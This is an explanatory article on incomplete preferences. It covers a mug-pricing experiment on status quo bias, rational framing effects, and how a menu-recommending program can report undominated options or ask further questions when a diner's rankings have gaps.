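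This gives a new explanation of why people so often stick with what they have. Psychologists usually attribute the habit to loss aversion, meaning that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. Sher and colleagues attribute it to caution about acting without a clear preference. They tested the idea by asking students to imagine a university mug and name a cut-off price. The final sample had 464 students in four groups:

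| Group | Cut-off | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Would sell the mug above this price | $11.23 |
| Buyers | Would buy the mug below this price | $7.02 |
| Choosers, asked about the money | Would take the money above this amount | $9.50 |
| Choosers, asked about the mug | Would take the mug below this amount | $7.36 |

Loss aversion can explain the $4.21 gap between owners and buyers, since owners give up a mug, but not easily the $2.14 gap between the two groups of choosers, who didn't own one. Both gaps make sense if people are reluctant to commit when the mug and the money are hard to compare.

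The experiment is weaker evidence that people have no preference within the gap. The mug was imaginary, and a student who valued it at an exact amount, but was unsure what that amount was, might also avoid committing to a figure near it. The researchers adapted the wording from an Italian study in which the shortest "tall" man averaged 181.5 cm and the tallest "not tall" man 160.5 cm. That study showed that people avoid making claims about borderline cases, and the mug results may partly reflect the same reluctance.

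Incomplete preferences also change how one should judge inconsistent choices. Economists usually consider it irrational to choose differently when the same options are described differently. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, point out that this standard assumes complete preferences. If the diner can't rank t0 and t6, a description emphasizing the fish may lead to one choice and a description emphasizing the red wine to the other, and neither choice is a mistake.

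Neither of the better policies is neutral when a program applies it. Under the status quo policy, a diner who starts with t0 keeps it when offered t6, and one who starts with t6 keeps it when offered t0, so whoever chooses the first suggestion decides the meal. Following precedents gradually fills in the order, because each arbitrary choice constrains later ones. A program that uses precedents should store them separately from the diner's statements, so that it can remove them without losing any stated preferences.

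### How much comparison one decision needs

Sven Ove Hansson argued in 1996 that most decisions don't require complete preferences. He started from the principles that the logic of preference should come from cases where preferences guide choices, and that people should avoid spending too much effort on comparisons. Preferences can guide a single decision even if they fall far short of a complete and transitive order. A diner who prefers t1 to each of the other seven menus has settled only seven of the 28 pairs but can already choose, so comparing t5 with t6 would be wasted effort.

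The requirements are stronger if the same preferences must also guide choice from every smaller set of options. Any two menus could be the only ones left, so the diner's preferences must be complete, meaning that the diner has compared every pair. Any three could also be the only ones left, so no three may form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next. Transitivity for ties requires one more condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with restaurants. If someone finds two restaurants equally acceptable among those within walking distance, and then gets a car and can reach more restaurants, either both must remain acceptable or neither.

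Da Silva Neves and Kaci justify completing the order on the grounds that the best menus may be unavailable. Hansson had this kind of restriction in mind, but a restaurant rarely has to prepare for every possible restriction. If at most one menu can sell out, the diner needs only a first and a second choice. Suppose the diner's preferences are transitive and the eight menus compete in a knockout tournament. Finding the winner takes seven comparisons. The runner-up must be one of the three menus that lost directly to the winner, so finding it takes two more. The total is nine, whereas a full ranking can take at least 16. The diner can leave the last two comparisons until the favourite sells out.

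A full order is more useful when options come and go constantly and each comparison is easy, because it saves repeated questions. But this is a reason for the person to compare more pairs. Filling in the missing comparisons for them saves that effort only by guessing the results.

### Three ways to answer with gaps left open

The main worked example shows what a program can do instead. Read with everything else equal, the diner's three statements rank t1 (fish, white wine, cake) above all the other menus, but t1 then sells out.

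The program can return every undominated menu, meaning every available menu that no other available menu beats. With t1 unavailable, it offers t3 (fish, red wine, cake) and t5 (meat, white wine, cake) without ranking them, because only t1 beat either one. At least one available menu beats each of the other five.

**The program can report what is true in every completion.** By Szpilrajn's theorem, any open pair can be ordered either way, so the comparisons that all completions share are exactly those the diner's statements imply. The program can report that t3 is better than t0, t2, t4, t6 and t7, but not how t3 compares with t5. In every completion, the best remaining menu comes with cake, so the kitchen can already prepare the dessert even though the best menu is still undetermined.

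It is useful to ask the diner one more question, "t3 or t5?", because either answer identifies a best menu. The order of some pairs of the remaining menus is still undecided, ten if the diner chooses t3 and five if the diner chooses t5, but none of these pairs matters for this meal. In larger problems, a method such as minimax regret can help choose the question.

| Method | Result after t1 sells out |
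|---|---|
| Undominated menus | t3 and t5, unranked |
| True in every completion | t3 beats five menus; t3 and t5 remain open; the best menu has cake |
| One more question | t3 or t5, depending on the answer |
| Highest-rank completion | t3 and t5 tie for first place |
| Lowest-rank completion | t3 comes first; t5 ties for last place with t4 and t6 |

The highest-rank completion leads to the same two menus as the first method, but it records them as equally good. The lowest-rank completion is more misleading because it puts t5 last, even though the only menu the diner has preferred to t5 is no longer available.

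Of the 63 strict rankings that fit the statements, 54 put t3 above t5. This is because t3 beats five other menus, which leaves more places for t5 below it than above it. A majority vote among the rankings therefore doesn't show how the diner compares the two. If the restaurant had only ever served t1, t3 and t5, only two rankings would fit the same statements, one with t3 above t5 and the other with t5 above t3.

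Leaving comparisons missing also causes problems. The list of undominated options can be too long to help. Suppose a customer has a favourite value for each of ten independent yes-or-no features, and a shop stocks every product that has exactly five of those favourite values. There are 252 such products, and none dominates another. In densely connected CP-nets, working out which comparisons are certain may take too long. Asking questions takes up the diner's time, and some diners will answer that they can't compare t3 and t5. The program should then accept that answer and offer both.

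### When a guess is harmless

Filling in missing comparisons is mostly harmless when a hidden preference exists and a wrong guess has minor consequences. If a program lists t3 first and the diner really prefers t5, the diner can order t5 and the program can correct its order. This works only if the diner sees t5. If the program shows just its top three menus, t5 may not be among them, and the mistake would go uncorrected.

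Filling in missing comparisons is also reasonable for prediction. Cailloux and Destercke distinguish models that describe what people do from models that help them decide. A supermarket that forecasts sales needs an estimate for every pair of products, and it can later check the estimates against its sales. Filling in comparisons from past choices can do harm when the model is meant to help someone decide. Cailloux and Destercke describe a recruiter whose past decisions turn out to be biased against a social group, and who wants a procedure that departs from them. A program that filled gaps by imitating those decisions would extend the bias to new applicants.

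Filling in a missing comparison is hardest to defend when the person has no preference and the decision matters to them. Suppose a patient can't rank a treatment that offers a longer life against one with milder side effects. A completed order may put either first or tie them, depending on the default. The default then replaces the patient's judgement, and someone reading the finished order can't tell that it did. Nishimura and Ok propose choosing the completion that changes choices least, but this still relies on the designer's idea of what counts as a small change.

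It is also sometimes unclear whether a hidden preference exists. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) describes someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against a career in law. Some philosophers conclude that this person's preferences are incomplete, others that they are indeterminate. If a program reports only what holds in every completion, its designers don't need to choose between these views.

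Some decisions need a ranking that the people concerned can't provide. A government that gives priority to the worst-off has to identify them, but lives differ in income, health and relationships, and people may be unable to rank some combinations of these. In a 2026 working paper, Burone asks whether anyone can measure well-being from such incomplete preferences without taking a substantive ethical position. If not, officials still have to fill the gaps, but they should defend the result as their own policy rather than present it as what people prefer.
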